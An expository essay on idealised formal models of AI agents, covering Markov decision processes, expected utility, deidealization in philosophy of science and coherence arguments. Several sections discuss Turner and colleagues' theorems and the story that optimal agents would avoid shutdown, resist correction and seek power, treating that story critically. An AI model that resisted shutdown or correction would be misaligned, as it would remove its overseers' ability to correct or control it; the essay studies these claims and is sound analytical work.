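# Idealised models of AI agents: what their narratives add, and what survives when the idealisations are relaxed

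## Formal models of agents and the idealisations in them

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that studies intelligent agents through mathematical models. The agents in these models are simple and exact. For instance, one always picks the best available action, and another weighs every possible hypothesis about its surroundings. Researchers prove theorems about such agents and usually explain the theorems with stories about machines, but these stories tend to go beyond what the theorems state.

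Suppose an agent can finish in one of three places, A, B or "off", and stays wherever it finishes. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these places in six ways. In four of them the highest reward is at A or B, so the best plan avoids "off". Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a much more general version of this counting result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Retold as a story, the result becomes "the machine will want to survive", although the count involves only places and rewards.

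Demski and Garrabrant (2019), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, discuss in *Embedded Agency* the project of building an AI system that pursues a real-world goal and has to learn for itself most of what it needs to know. They argue that, besides engineering, this project involves working out what it means to build such a system, or to optimise a realistic goal in a physical environment. A formal model gives at least a partial answer, because a theorist can state exactly how the agent in it works. Formal models are also useful because the systems that worry safety researchers may not exist yet. Turner and colleagues point out that one may want to reason about future learning agents whose details nobody knows, and a theorem that covers all reward functions doesn't require those details.

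### The basic formalism

Many of the models build on the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018) introduce it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook on learning from rewards. An agent and an environment interact in discrete time steps. At each step the agent observes the state, a description of its situation, and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single number, and enters a new state. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

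A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for each situation it can be in. In the simplest case it is a table with one action per state. To compare policies, a theorist needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times, and the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, does this job. The total is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

so that with γ = 0.9 a reward one step later counts for nine tenths as much. An optimal policy is one whose expected total no other policy exceeds. As γ approaches 1, early gains and losses wash out and the long-run average reward per step decides which policy is best. Turner and colleagues call policies that maximise this average "average-optimal".

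Decision theory supplies the rest of the vocabulary. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability that the action leads to each. An idealised agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, a rule stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

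One of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot that collects empty cans in an office, makes a convenient case for a calculation. Its battery is low, and it can either search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one. Searching may drain the battery completely, in which case a person has to rescue the robot, and Sutton and Barto score a rescue at −3. The other numbers here are invented for illustration. Let a successful search yield two cans on average, let waiting yield one, let the chance of draining the battery be 0.3, and let each can be worth one unit of utility. Then

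EU(search) = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) = 0.5

EU(wait) = 1 × 1 = 1

and the robot should wait. If the chance of draining the battery were 0.1, searching would come to 1.5 and the verdict would flip. The break-even point is 0.2.

This calculation looks only one step ahead, whereas an MDP also counts later rewards. The robot can also drive back to its base and recharge, which gives no reward at that step. Suppose that a search on a high battery also yields two cans and leaves the battery high with probability 0.7, and set γ to 0.9. Starting on a low battery, waiting for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Recharging whenever the battery is low and searching whenever it is high is worth about 14.2, and no other policy does better. Recharging is therefore the optimal action on a low battery, even though it has the lowest immediate reward of the three actions.

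The language of utility and the language of reward fit together if we treat the whole run of events as the outcome and its discounted total reward as the utility. Whether rewards can express every goal is a separate question. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

### Idealisation and abstraction

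An idealisation is a distortion in a model that the modeller accepts in order to derive results. It differs from a mistake because the modeller knows the assumption is false. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) gives several examples from physics. Physicists treat the Earth as a point particle when they calculate its motion around the Sun, and Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom has a nucleus at rest, as if it were infinitely massive.

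Abstraction means leaving a feature out of a model without misrepresenting that feature. For example, a model of the can-collecting robot that omits the colour of its casing is more abstract than one that includes it.

A single modelling choice can involve both abstraction and idealisation, and Sutton and Barto describe the MDP as "mathematically idealized" and also as a considerable abstraction. The robot's battery, for example, has only two levels in the model. Grouping many levels of charge as "high" or "low" is abstraction, because it leaves out detail. But the model also uses one fixed probability that a search will drain a low battery, whereas a real battery that has only just dropped to "low" is surely less likely to run flat than one that has been low for an hour. The Markov assumption therefore makes the model false of the real robot in this respect.

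Modellers idealise for different purposes. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) applies three categories of idealisation from the philosophers of science Elliott-Graves and Weisberg to formal models of decision-making. Galilean idealisation simplifies a problem to make it tractable. Minimal idealisation keeps only the factors that matter most to the phenomenon. In multiple-models idealisation, researchers build several related but incompatible models, each for a different aspect of a problem. On this account, models in the style of theoretical computer science mostly rely on minimal and multiple-models idealisation.

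The same work borrows Weisberg's point about Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which simulated residents move house according to a simple rule. Assuming that agents are rational means specifying a procedure that they follow, and the model explains segregation in a real city only if something analogous to that procedure describes the people who live there. Deidealization is the work needed to apply an idealised model to a particular target. It includes establishing this kind of link as well as removing false assumptions.

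Expected utility theory has two uses. Economists have often used it to describe how people decide, while philosophers tend to treat it as a standard for how people should decide. When someone violates the theory, that is evidence against the description but not direct evidence against the standard, since the person may simply fall short of it. But an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine suggests that theories of rationality may themselves be wrong for some circumstances. Many of them count it as an error to put short-term goals ahead of long-term plans, as people living in poverty often do.

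### What agent models usually assume

A handful of idealisations recur across agent models. They are separable, and a given model may make some of them without the rest.

In formal models, the agent usually knows its options. In the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, the learning agent starts with the set of possible states and the set of possible actions, and it fully observes the state of the environment. It may have to learn what its actions do, but unlike a person looking for work, it never has to discover that an action exists.

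One idealisation is unlimited computation. An optimal policy is the best one in the set, however hard it would be to find. Turner and colleagues give the example of an environment with 10^(10^10) actions where, at one state, a single action leads to one desirable place and a single other action leads to another. A learner that tries actions at random will almost never find either, but an optimal policy takes whichever is better under the reward function. They note that, by the same logic, there exists a policy under which the reader picks a winning lottery ticket. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a universal learner, takes the idealisation further by weighing all computable environments at once, and no computer could run it.

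A closely related idealisation is that the agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant describe an imaginary video-game player called Alexei, who holds the whole game in his head. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses will produce. Sutton and Barto remark that a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. This cannot happen to an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, because the solution follows from the mechanism.

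In the standard models, the agent's goal is fixed. An expected-utility maximiser has one utility function throughout, and the reward in an MDP is part of the task's definition. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the agent's body, because the agent must not be able to alter it at will.

Theorists also often assume that the agent behaves optimally. This is not quite the same as assuming unlimited computation, since a program that uses little computation could behave optimally in the can-collecting problem, which has two states and a few actions. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to formally represent "highly intelligent agents", but acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in high-dimensional environments.

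The last common idealisation is that the agent is separate from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through a screen and acts on only through a controller, and he does not exist inside it. They call agents of this type "dualistic" and contrast Alexei with Emmy, who is part of the environment she is trying to change and faces obstacles that he does not. In the MDP framework, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, so a robot's motors and sensors usually count as environment even though they are part of its body.

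### Statement, interpretation and story

Readers encounter results about these agents as a mathematical statement, an interpretation of its symbols, and an accompanying causal story, as in the survival example.

The mathematical statement is a corollary in Turner and colleagues about 1-cycles, which are states that an agent can remain in for ever. Suppose that an agent can reach at least two 1-cycles, one of which is the chosen state. The rewards in any reward function can be reassigned to the states in every possible order. At least as many of these orders make it average-optimal only to end up somewhere else as make it average-optimal only to end up in the chosen state. If the agent can reach a third 1-cycle, then for some reward functions strictly more orders favour ending up somewhere else. For example, if the agent must end up in one of three 1-cycles, with rewards 1, 2 and 3, four of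 the six orders favour ending up somewhere else and two favour the chosen state.

The modeller has to choose what these symbols stand for, because the mathematics is compatible with several readings. Turner and colleagues read a 1-cycle as a robot idling in the middle of a room. On this reading, the corollary implies that average-optimal robots tend not to stay on that spot, though they may well pass through it. They also read a terminal state, a 1-cycle that no action leaves, as shutdown. An agent cannot pass through a terminal state, so here the corollary implies that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man the same kind of state is "game over". Sutton and Barto use terminal states for the end of any episode, including the moment a robot escapes from a maze, where the usual reward of −1 per step encourages the robot to escape as quickly as possible.

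The causal story that Turner and colleagues tell adds events to the formal model. Designers start out in control of an agent that optimises average reward in the real world. The agent begins to misbehave, and the designers try to deactivate it. Turner and colleagues write, "Average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The MDP behind the corollary has one agent, no designers and no misbehaviour. Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

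Turner (2022) makes the same inference within a few lines, in the abstract of a dissertation that extends this work. Turner writes that most reward functions "have optimal policies which avoid deactivation", and that since most agent goals conflict with human ones, the agent "would very probably resist correction". "Most" refers to a count of reward functions, but "very probably" describes an agent that somebody has built and deployed. Inferring the probability from the count requires some view of which reward functions developers actually write. Turner and colleagues observe that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some of the shuffled versions may be more likely than others to occur in practice.

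## How idealised models are relaxed, and what narratives add to them

Turner moves from a theorem to a prediction, much as physicists and economists draw conclusions about real systems from models with assumptions they know to be false. Philosophers of science have asked when such a step is legitimate and what a scientist has to do to take it. They write mainly about atoms, gases and markets, so applying their answers to models of AI agents is an extrapolation.

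### Removing idealisations one at a time

The traditional view is that scientists can remove a model's idealisations later. McMullin (1985), in *Galilean Idealization*, defended simplified models on the ground that scientists can improve them by "gradually adding back the complexities". One of his examples is Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom, which used Newton's mechanics even though the electron moves fast enough for relativity to matter. Luo and Chua recount how Arnold Sommerfeld extended the theory to relativistic orbits. The extended theory predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, a small splitting of its lines, and it gives the same results as Bohr's when the electron moves much more slowly than light. So Bohr's results did not essentially depend on ignoring relativity.

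The Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak turned the idea into a general method, which he called concretization. As Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) describe it in *Deidealization*, a scientist first states how the most important quantities depend on one another under ideal conditions, and then removes those conditions step by step. Normally, after a few corrections, the scientist removes all the remaining conditions together and checks that the resulting errors stay below some threshold ε.

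Kuipers, in *Conceptual Concretization*, finds the same pattern in the theory of reasoning. When a standard Bayesian reasoner learns some evidence E, it becomes certain of E, and its new probability for a hypothesis H is its old probability of H given E. Real observers are often less than certain of what they saw. A rule due to Richard Jeffrey allows for this by letting the reasoner end up with any probability q for E:

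P_new(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not E)

Suppose someone thinks that rain has probability 0.8 if the sky is dark and 0.1 if it isn't, and a look through a grimy window leaves them 70% sure that the sky is dark. Jeffrey's rule gives rain a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. The Bayesian rule requires them to treat the sky as certainly dark, which gives 0.8. Setting the probability of a dark sky to 1 turns Jeffrey's rule into the Bayesian one, so the idealised model is a special case of the relaxed model. In Peruzzi and Cevolani's (2022) definition of deidealization, the new model has the same target as the old one, drops one of its idealised assumptions, and contains the old model as a special case.

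Few relaxations are tidier than this one, but Jeffrey's reasoner still has exact probabilities for everything and knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. In most sciences, modellers have to change several things at once to make a model more realistic, and the old model may then not be a special case of the new one.

### Assumptions that do not come apart

Some critics doubt that scientists can usually relax assumptions one at a time. Reiss (2012) argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Economics* that a modeller normally cannot change only the assumption that seems too unrealistic, because the assumptions depend on one another.

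Anna Alexandrova adds that some assumptions have no realistic counterpart. She calls them "derivation facilitators" because their purpose is to make the mathematics work. A theorist may assume, for instance, that each person's valuation of a good is drawn from a continuous probability distribution. As Knuuttila and Morgan report her argument, people may not form their valuations by drawing from a distribution at all, so it is unclear whether a discrete distribution would be more realistic, or what change would be. The discount rate γ in a Markov decision process is partly an assumption of this kind. It can represent impatience, but it also keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite, and there may be no fact about a particular robot that makes 0.9 more accurate than 0.99.

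Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, gives the objection its most general form. Many philosophers hold that an idealised model succeeds because its accurate parts do the work, while its false parts distort only what is irrelevant. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, for example, call an idealisation "harmless" if correcting it would make little difference to the prediction. Rice argues that this defence requires three assumptions:

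- In the real system, the contribution of the features that matter can be isolated from the contribution of those that don't.
- In the model, the contribution of the accurate parts can be isolated from that of the inaccurate parts.
- The accurate parts correspond to the features that matter, and the inaccurate parts distort only the other features.

Rice thinks that many of the best scientific models do not meet these conditions. They are "holistically distorted", meaning that their assumptions interact and together misrepresent most features of the target. The Markov assumption may be an example. It is part of the definition of a state. The value of every policy is defined in terms of states, and an optimal policy is defined in terms of value, so no theorem about optimal policies would survive without the assumption.

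Rice thinks such models are still useful because they let scientists apply mathematical techniques that they could not otherwise use. He also thinks a distorted model can explain something about a real system if the two share certain patterns of dependence. This means that if changing one quantity changes another in the model, the same holds in the real system, perhaps for entirely different reasons. Researchers in agent foundations can defend their models this way too, but they have to show that the pattern is shared, and the realism of a few assumptions is not enough to show this.

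### Details that may add nothing

A different objection is that relaxing a model can be pointless even when it is possible. Michael Weisberg holds that adding minor factors back to a minimal idealisation, which keeps only the core causes, makes the model more detailed but does not improve the explanation. Robert Batterman goes further and calls such improvements "illusory". He thinks an idealisation can itself contribute to an explanation by showing that certain details are irrelevant. Angela Potochnik argues from scientific practice. Luo and Chua report her view that scientists make little effort to eliminate idealisations or control their influence, and that some idealisations are permanent because nobody aims to remove them.

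These complaints are hard to combine with Rice's. If a minimal model explains by isolating the core causes, those causes must be separable from the rest, and Rice denies that they generally are. Knuuttila and Morgan notice the same tension, because this version of minimal idealisation presupposes that both models and the world can be divided neatly into parts. Batterman's version does not rely on isolating causes, but it does require showing that the missing details are irrelevant. A theorist who ignores limits on computation because they "only add detail" therefore needs to argue that the result would be much the same with the limits in place.

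*On Leszek Nowak's Conception of the Unity of Science* finds two difficulties with Nowak's scheme: scientists cannot concretize many idealising assumptions, and concretizing does not always improve explanation or prediction.

### Four kinds of deidealization

Knuuttila and Morgan share many of these doubts, but they argue that deidealization in practice involves several kinds of constructive work. Very little of it is idealization in reverse, as philosophers have taken it to be. One reason is that modellers often start with something simple, perhaps a piece of mathematics from another field, so they have no earlier, richer description to go back to. This fits many agent models, whose inventors began with utility functions and decision processes rather than by simplifying an actual machine.

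Knuuttila and Morgan distinguish four processes. Recomposing means rebuilding a model to include causes the modeller left out. Some of these causes may be negligible alone but important together, and others may depend on causes already in the model, so that adding them changes the existing parts. Reformulating means changing the model's mathematical or other form. Game theorists, for instance, can write a game as a table of payoffs, a branching tree of choices or a set of possible solutions, and each form suits different uses.

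Concretizing means replacing an abstract concept with a more specific one. For example, "the economy" can become a path with cyclical ups and downs, or a system that relates the inputs and outputs of every industry. (Nowak uses "concretization" differently, to mean the stepwise removal of ideal conditions.) Situating means fitting the model to a particular kind of case. When economists moved the model of supply and demand from goods to labour, they ended up with the concept of "voluntary unemployment", according to which people without work have chosen leisure. This concept resulted from applying the model to labour, whether or not any vacancies existed.

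Knuuttila and Morgan illustrate all four processes with the concept of utility. In economic theory, utility is the value a person gets from a good, and the symbol U can stand for the value of a concert, a hot shower or an artificial limb. Health economists needed a way to compare treatments, so they concretized utility as the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in full health as 1 and death as 0.

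To calculate with this measure, they also had to reformulate the model, which included choosing a scale. The usual scale treats equal steps as equally valuable. A hip replacement that lifts a patient from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years would yield two quality-adjusted life years, as many as a treatment that lifts someone from 0.05 to 0.25 for the same period. Knuuttila and Morgan doubt that the steps are equivalent, especially near the ends of the scale.

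Valuations of health also vary with age, gender, nationality and family circumstances. To explain this variation, an economist has to recompose the model to include such factors, although they are unlikely to be independent of each other. Statistical residuals, the differences these factors don't explain, can then point to missing causes. Finally, a hospital or insurer has to situate the model by filling in survey results from the relevant patients, the costs of particular treatments and the rules of the national health system. None of these steps recovers a realistic account of utility that earlier economists had simplified away.

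Another of their cases is even closer to agent foundations. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight gave "economic man", the rational consumer of economic theory, perfect knowledge of the present and perfect foresight. One could relax this by making him a little ignorant, but it isn't obvious what sort of ignorance to add, because Knight distinguished risk, where one can write down a probability distribution, from genuine uncertainty, where one cannot. He later remarked that his economic man was really a slot machine, with no intelligence or power of reasoning. Someone who already knows everything has no need to reason. Knuuttila and Morgan conclude that relaxing Knight's model would require putting intelligence into it, which they describe as a considerable problem in artificial intelligence. The same difficulty arises for any idealised agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs, because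 theorists who remove this omniscience still need to say how the agent thinks.

### The superstar firm

Scientists sometimes relax a model by adding a narrative and leaving the equations unchanged, rather than by writing another model. Knuuttila and Morgan mention that de-idealising can involve a change in the form of representation, and later work in the philosophy of science develops this suggestion for narratives. A narrative in this sense connects events causally, whereas a chronicle only puts them in order of time. The main case study, from economics, shows in unusual detail where a narrative goes beyond the mathematics.

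The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages rather than to owners as profits. Economists long regarded it as fairly stable, but in recent decades it has fallen in many industrialised countries. Economists disagree about why, and have blamed technology, trade, social norms and labour market institutions. David Autor and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation based on their superstar firm model, which modifies a standard model of international trade.

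In the model, an entrepreneur pays a cost κ to enter an industry without knowing the new firm's productivity z, which is drawn at random from a known distribution. Firms with a high z use more inputs, win a larger share of the market and have higher markups, meaning their prices are further above their costs. Labour is the only factor of production, so a high markup goes with a low labour share. If we ignore fixed costs, a firm that makes a product for 8 and sells it for 10 has a labour share of 80%.

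The model uses the quantity c* to represent how "tough" the market is. When the market becomes tougher, each firm cuts its markup, which raises its own labour share. But sales also shift towards the most productive firms, whose labour shares are low. Whether the overall labour share rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

Some invented numbers show that the answer can go either way. Suppose there are two firms with equal sales, one with a labour share of 80% and a more productive one with 60%, so that the aggregate share is 70%. After the market toughens, the two shares rise to 82% and 62%. If the productive firm's part of total sales goes up to 70%, 60% or 55%, the aggregate labour share becomes, respectively,

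0.30 × 0.82 + 0.70 × 0.62 = 0.68

0.40 × 0.82 + 0.60 × 0.62 = 0.70

0.45 × 0.82 + 0.55 × 0.62 = 0.71

In the actual model, the change in the aggregate labour share depends on the shape of the productivity distribution. Autor and colleagues prove that the share falls if the distribution is log-convex (loosely, if it has a long tail of very productive firms), because the shift in sales then dominates. For other shapes, it rises or stays the same.

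At the end of their mathematical appendix, Autor and colleagues summarise their results, for the log-convex case only, as a sequence of events: the market toughens, sales move to larger firms, and each firm's labour share rises, yet the aggregate share falls. In the main text they retell this sequence as a causal story. Globalization or greater competition makes markets tougher, "causing low-productivity firms to shrink and exit", and superstar firms take over a larger part of production. The word "firm" now means more than a draw from a probability distribution, since the article's examples of superstar firms include Google, Amazon and Uber.

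A writer recomposes the model by selecting one of the three outcomes and arranging the results as a chain of events. The equations contain no such chain, and the theorems give no reason to prefer one outcome over the others. The writer concretizes the model by replacing "market toughness" with "globalization", and relations between variables with verbs such as "shrink" and "exit". The philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls such verbs "thick causal concepts", because they convey much more than the word "cause". In practice the two processes overlap, since arranging results into a causal story requires concrete verbs.

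Concretizing adds to a claim's content about the world, and so adds ways for the claim to be false. In Cartwright's example, educating the person who makes a household's decisions improves its children's nutrition in both India and Bangladesh. The more concrete claim that educating mothers does so is true in India but false in Bangladesh, where fathers and mothers-in-law make these decisions. Autor and colleagues' story can be false in the same way. If cost-saving technology or competition between online platforms toughened the market, then "the market became tougher" is true and "globalization made the market tougher" is false, but the theorem is unaffected.

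The story is still legitimate, partly because a concrete claim is easier to test. Economists can look for evidence that trade in particular toughened markets, and can check whether productivity has a log-convex distribution. Autor and colleagues also had a good reason to choose the outcome in which the labour share falls, because it did fall and they wanted to explain why. Someone who tells a story to predict what a future machine will do has no observed outcome to guide the choice, and so needs another reason to select one of the possibilities that the mathematics allows.

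### Partial relaxation

A narrative can connect a model to the world without giving anyone grounds to trust the connection. Luo and Chua are concerned with what would justify that trust. They think critics of deidealization have attacked an impossible standard. Weisberg, for instance, takes the ultimate goal of Galilean idealisation to be a complete representation of the target. No science has one, so no idealised model would be justified by this standard. On Luo and Chua's more modest reading of McMullin, a model gains some justification if a scientist can show that it is close enough, for the purpose at hand, to something more realistic, which may itself be idealised in other ways. They find three procedures in physics for showing this.

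Intra-model deidealization varies a parameter within one family of models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, ignores the volume of gas particles and the forces between them. Van der Waals's equation includes both:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a represents the strength of the forces and b the volume of the particles, and setting both to zero recovers the ideal law. With the usual constants for carbon dioxide, the pressures given by the two equations differ by about a third of one per cent for one mole at 350 kelvin in a 25-litre container. In a quarter of a litre, the ideal law gives about 116 bar and van der Waals's equation about 82. The comparison shows where the ideal law is accurate enough to use, even though van der Waals's equation is still far from exact.

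The same exercise works for the can-collecting robot. A robot that looks only one step ahead (γ = 0) does best to wait when its battery is low. With the numbers used earlier, waiting stays optimal until γ reaches about 0.59. Above that value the robot should recharge, so the advice to wait no longer holds at γ = 0.9.

Luo and Chua connect this kind of test with a principle from the philosopher of physics John Earman, that an effect does not count as genuine if it disappears when the idealisations are removed. Removing only one idealisation may not be enough to satisfy this principle, because the effect may still depend on another. For example, a result about agents could hold when their computation is limited but fail once the agent is part of its environment.

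Inter-model deidealization compares models that no common parameter connects. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists suspected that this assumption produced the models' singularities, where curvature becomes infinite. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved singularity theorems that do not assume this symmetry. The theorems define a singularity differently, as a path through spacetime that ends and cannot be extended. Luo and Chua argue that the two notions are continuous enough for the theorems to support the older models. The theorems have their own conditions, including the existence of "trapped surfaces", and mathematicians later showed that such surfaces can form under generic conditions.

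This type of comparison can even cross domains. Physicists define the energy of gravitational waves precisely only in models where spacetime is flat at infinity. Luo and Chua endorse, with some caution, an argument that these waves carry energy because they behave like electromagnetic waves, both mathematically and when they reach a detector. Their caution is appropriate because a mathematical resemblance between two domains may be a coincidence, and showing that it is also physical requires a separate argument.

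Measurement deidealization compares a model's predictions with observations as scientists refine both. A single successful prediction is weak evidence for a model. The errors should shrink as the model improves, and their pattern should indicate what to correct. Newton's theory at first yielded only about half the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit, but Alexis Clairaut recovered the other half by carrying the calculation to a higher order of approximation. Bohr's model predicted an important constant of the hydrogen spectrum to three figures, but experiments beyond the cases where it had succeeded revealed discrepancies that no refinement could remove, and physicists gave it up.

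Luo and Chua use this procedure to answer the claim that scientists leave their idealisations unchecked. Weisberg discusses the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of tiny elements that point up or down, as a minimal model that needs no relaxing. Yet most physicists at first considered it irrelevant to real magnets, and they came to value it for studying phase transitions only in the 1960s, after new measurements. One of these concerned δ, a number that describes how a fluid behaves near its critical point. Older theories predicted a δ of 3, the Ising model predicted about 5.2, and experiments suggested about 4.2. On this figure alone the Ising model was only slightly closer than the older theories, but further refinements of the model and the experiments brought their values closer together.

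Some philosophers will find this account too permissive, since comparing a model with measurements looks like ordinary testing. Luo and Chua would give up the word "deidealization" for such comparisons, as long as everyone agrees that they help to justify the model. The more serious limitation for agent models is practical, because measurement needs an existing system that resembles the agent in the theorem, and many of these theorems are about agents that nobody can build.

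### Questions for models of agents

When someone relaxes an idealisation, one of four things can happen to a result. It may hold unchanged, as Bohr's calculations for a single electron did when elliptical orbits replaced circular ones. It may hold in a weaker form, as the ideal gas law does when it becomes an approximation. It may hold only under new conditions, as singularities do in the theorems of Penrose and Hawking. Or it may fail, like the advice to wait for a robot with γ = 0.9.

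These grades apply to descriptive uses of a model; a model that serves as a standard for how agents ought to reason raises other issues. They also apply to the theorem and not to the story, which needs separate examination. For any theorem about an idealised agent that comes with a story about a machine, it therefore helps to ask:

1. What exactly is proved, and under which assumptions?
2. Which of the possibilities allowed by the mathematics does the story select, and in what order does it arrange them?
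3. Which abstract terms does the story make concrete, and what evidence supports that reading over others?
4. What happens to the result in a model with fewer or weaker idealisations?

It is already clear how Turner and colleagues' corollary about shutdown differs from the story told about it. The fourth question remains, which is whether the tendency to avoid shutdown persists in agents that are less than optimal, or whose designers chose the reward function with some care.

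## The expected-utility maximiser and the coherence arguments

Turner and colleagues' theorems are about agents that already maximise something. Many writers on AI safety also try to explain why capable machines would become maximisers. They use a "coherence argument", which combines a theorem from the 1940s with the example of an agent that loses money by trading in circles.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

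John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, worked out when a utility function can describe an agent's choices between lotteries. A lottery is an option that assigns probabilities to outcomes, such as a coin toss for a dinner or a guaranteed dinner. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z yields lottery X with probability p and lottery Z otherwise. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, and it is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other.

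The theorem uses four axioms, which Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, gives in essentially this form:

1. Completeness: for all lotteries X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y or weakly prefers Y to X.
2. Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
3. Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then for every lottery Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1, it strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z.
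4. Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that it strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to Y, and Y to qX + (1 − q)Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's.

One can construct u from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a dinner and a dinner to nothing. Set u(holiday) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0, and offer the agent either the dinner or a chance p of the holiday. If it is indifferent at p = 0.3, then u(dinner) = 0.3. An agent that satisfies the axioms will then turn down the dinner for an even chance of the holiday, but not for a one-in-five chance.

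The number 0.3 marks the point at which the agent's choices switch. It doesn't have to correspond to anything inside the agent, which could satisfy the axioms by looking up every answer in a table. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) distinguishes the claim that a machine calculates expected utilities from the weaker claim that it acts as if it did. The theorem supports only the weaker claim, which Bales thinks is enough to predict behaviour.

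### Trading in circles

The theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to satisfy the axioms, but money pumps are supposed to supply one. In Bales's example, a trader with an apple pays a penny to swap it for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. The trader then has an apple again but is three pennies poorer, and a hundred rounds would cost £3. No utility function over the three items fits these trades, because it would need u(banana) > u(apple), u(carrot) > u(banana) and u(apple) > u(carrot), which imply u(apple) > u(apple).

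A trader that looked ahead might refuse the first swap. Thornley therefore describes a stricter kind of money-pump argument, in which the agent ends up worse off even though it knows every offer in advance.

Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in papers from 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in later essays. Roughly, the argument is that developers put a great deal of work into making a machine capable, and this work also removes inconsistent preferences, because they waste resources and let others exploit the machine. The finished machine would therefore maximise expected utility, so it would have a goal and act to change the world to achieve it. Many authors further argue that it would acquire power and resist shutdown, and separate theorems address that claim.

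The central idea, as stated in the essay *Why you must maximize expected utility*, is that anyone trying to steer the future in a consistent direction "must be an expected utility maximizer". Grace (2021), in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, breaks the story into steps so that readers can examine each one separately. One step is that maximising expected utility is "pretty much the same as being goal-directed".

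Most of this story is missing from the theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent has preferences but no history, so it cannot lose money and then improve. The storyteller "recomposes" the model, to use Knuuttila and Morgan's term, by adding people who exploit the agent and a process that repairs it.

People who tell this story also treat a standard of rationality as a prediction about advanced machines. Thornley notes that philosophers usually offer money pumps as evidence that rationality requires the axioms, whereas writers on AI safety offer them as evidence that advanced machines will satisfy the axioms.

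In the theorem, a utility function merely represents an agent's choices, whereas in the story it drives the agent's behaviour. In a new situation, a machine driven by a utility function will look for fresh ways to bring about whatever the function ranks highest. The look-up table has no tendency to search for anything, although the same function represents its choices.

Finally, the story assumes that outcomes are states of the world. In the theorem, an outcome can be anything the agent has preferences about, including a complete sequence of its own movements. The story depends on the narrower meaning, because otherwise a machine might be able to maximise its utility without changing much outside itself.

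### The twitching machine

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows that if outcomes are histories, meaning complete records of what the agent observes and does, every policy maximises some utility function. For a given policy, this function assigns 1 to each step at which the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 to every other step. The policy maximises the total because it scores 1 at every step, and no policy can score more.

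Under this utility function, a robot that only twitches scores 1,000 over 1,000 steps. If it spent ten of those steps protecting its power supply instead, it would score 990. The twitching robot is therefore a perfect utility maximiser, although it pursues nothing and the utility function gives it no reason to defend itself. Even the fruit trader can count as a utility maximiser. Bales points out that if we treat "a banana at time 1" and "a banana at time 2" as different outcomes, the trader's behaviour is no longer cyclic.

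Shah argues only that intelligence alone does not imply goal-directed behaviour. He treats whether people are likely to build goal-directed machines as a separate question. Someone can agree with him about the theorem and still expect dangerous goals, because developers want machines that get things done.

Defenders of coherence arguments reply that utility over histories is the wrong thing to consider. If utility depends only on the state of the world at the end, maximising it restricts behaviour. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* proves a result of this kind by working backwards from the final states. At each step, an optimal policy moves to a state from which it can reach the highest final value. A policy cannot be optimal if it chooses X over Y from one state and Y over X from another when both options are available from each, unless X and Y have equal value.

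The twitching robot does this. Suppose it has wheels and could reach either the kitchen or the hall, but twitches on the spot wherever someone puts it. If it starts in the kitchen, it stays there, which is optimal only if u(kitchen) ≥ u(hall), and if it starts in the hall, it stays there, which is optimal only if u(hall) ≥ u(kitchen). The two rooms must therefore have equal utility, so on this measure the robot has no goal concerning where it ends up.

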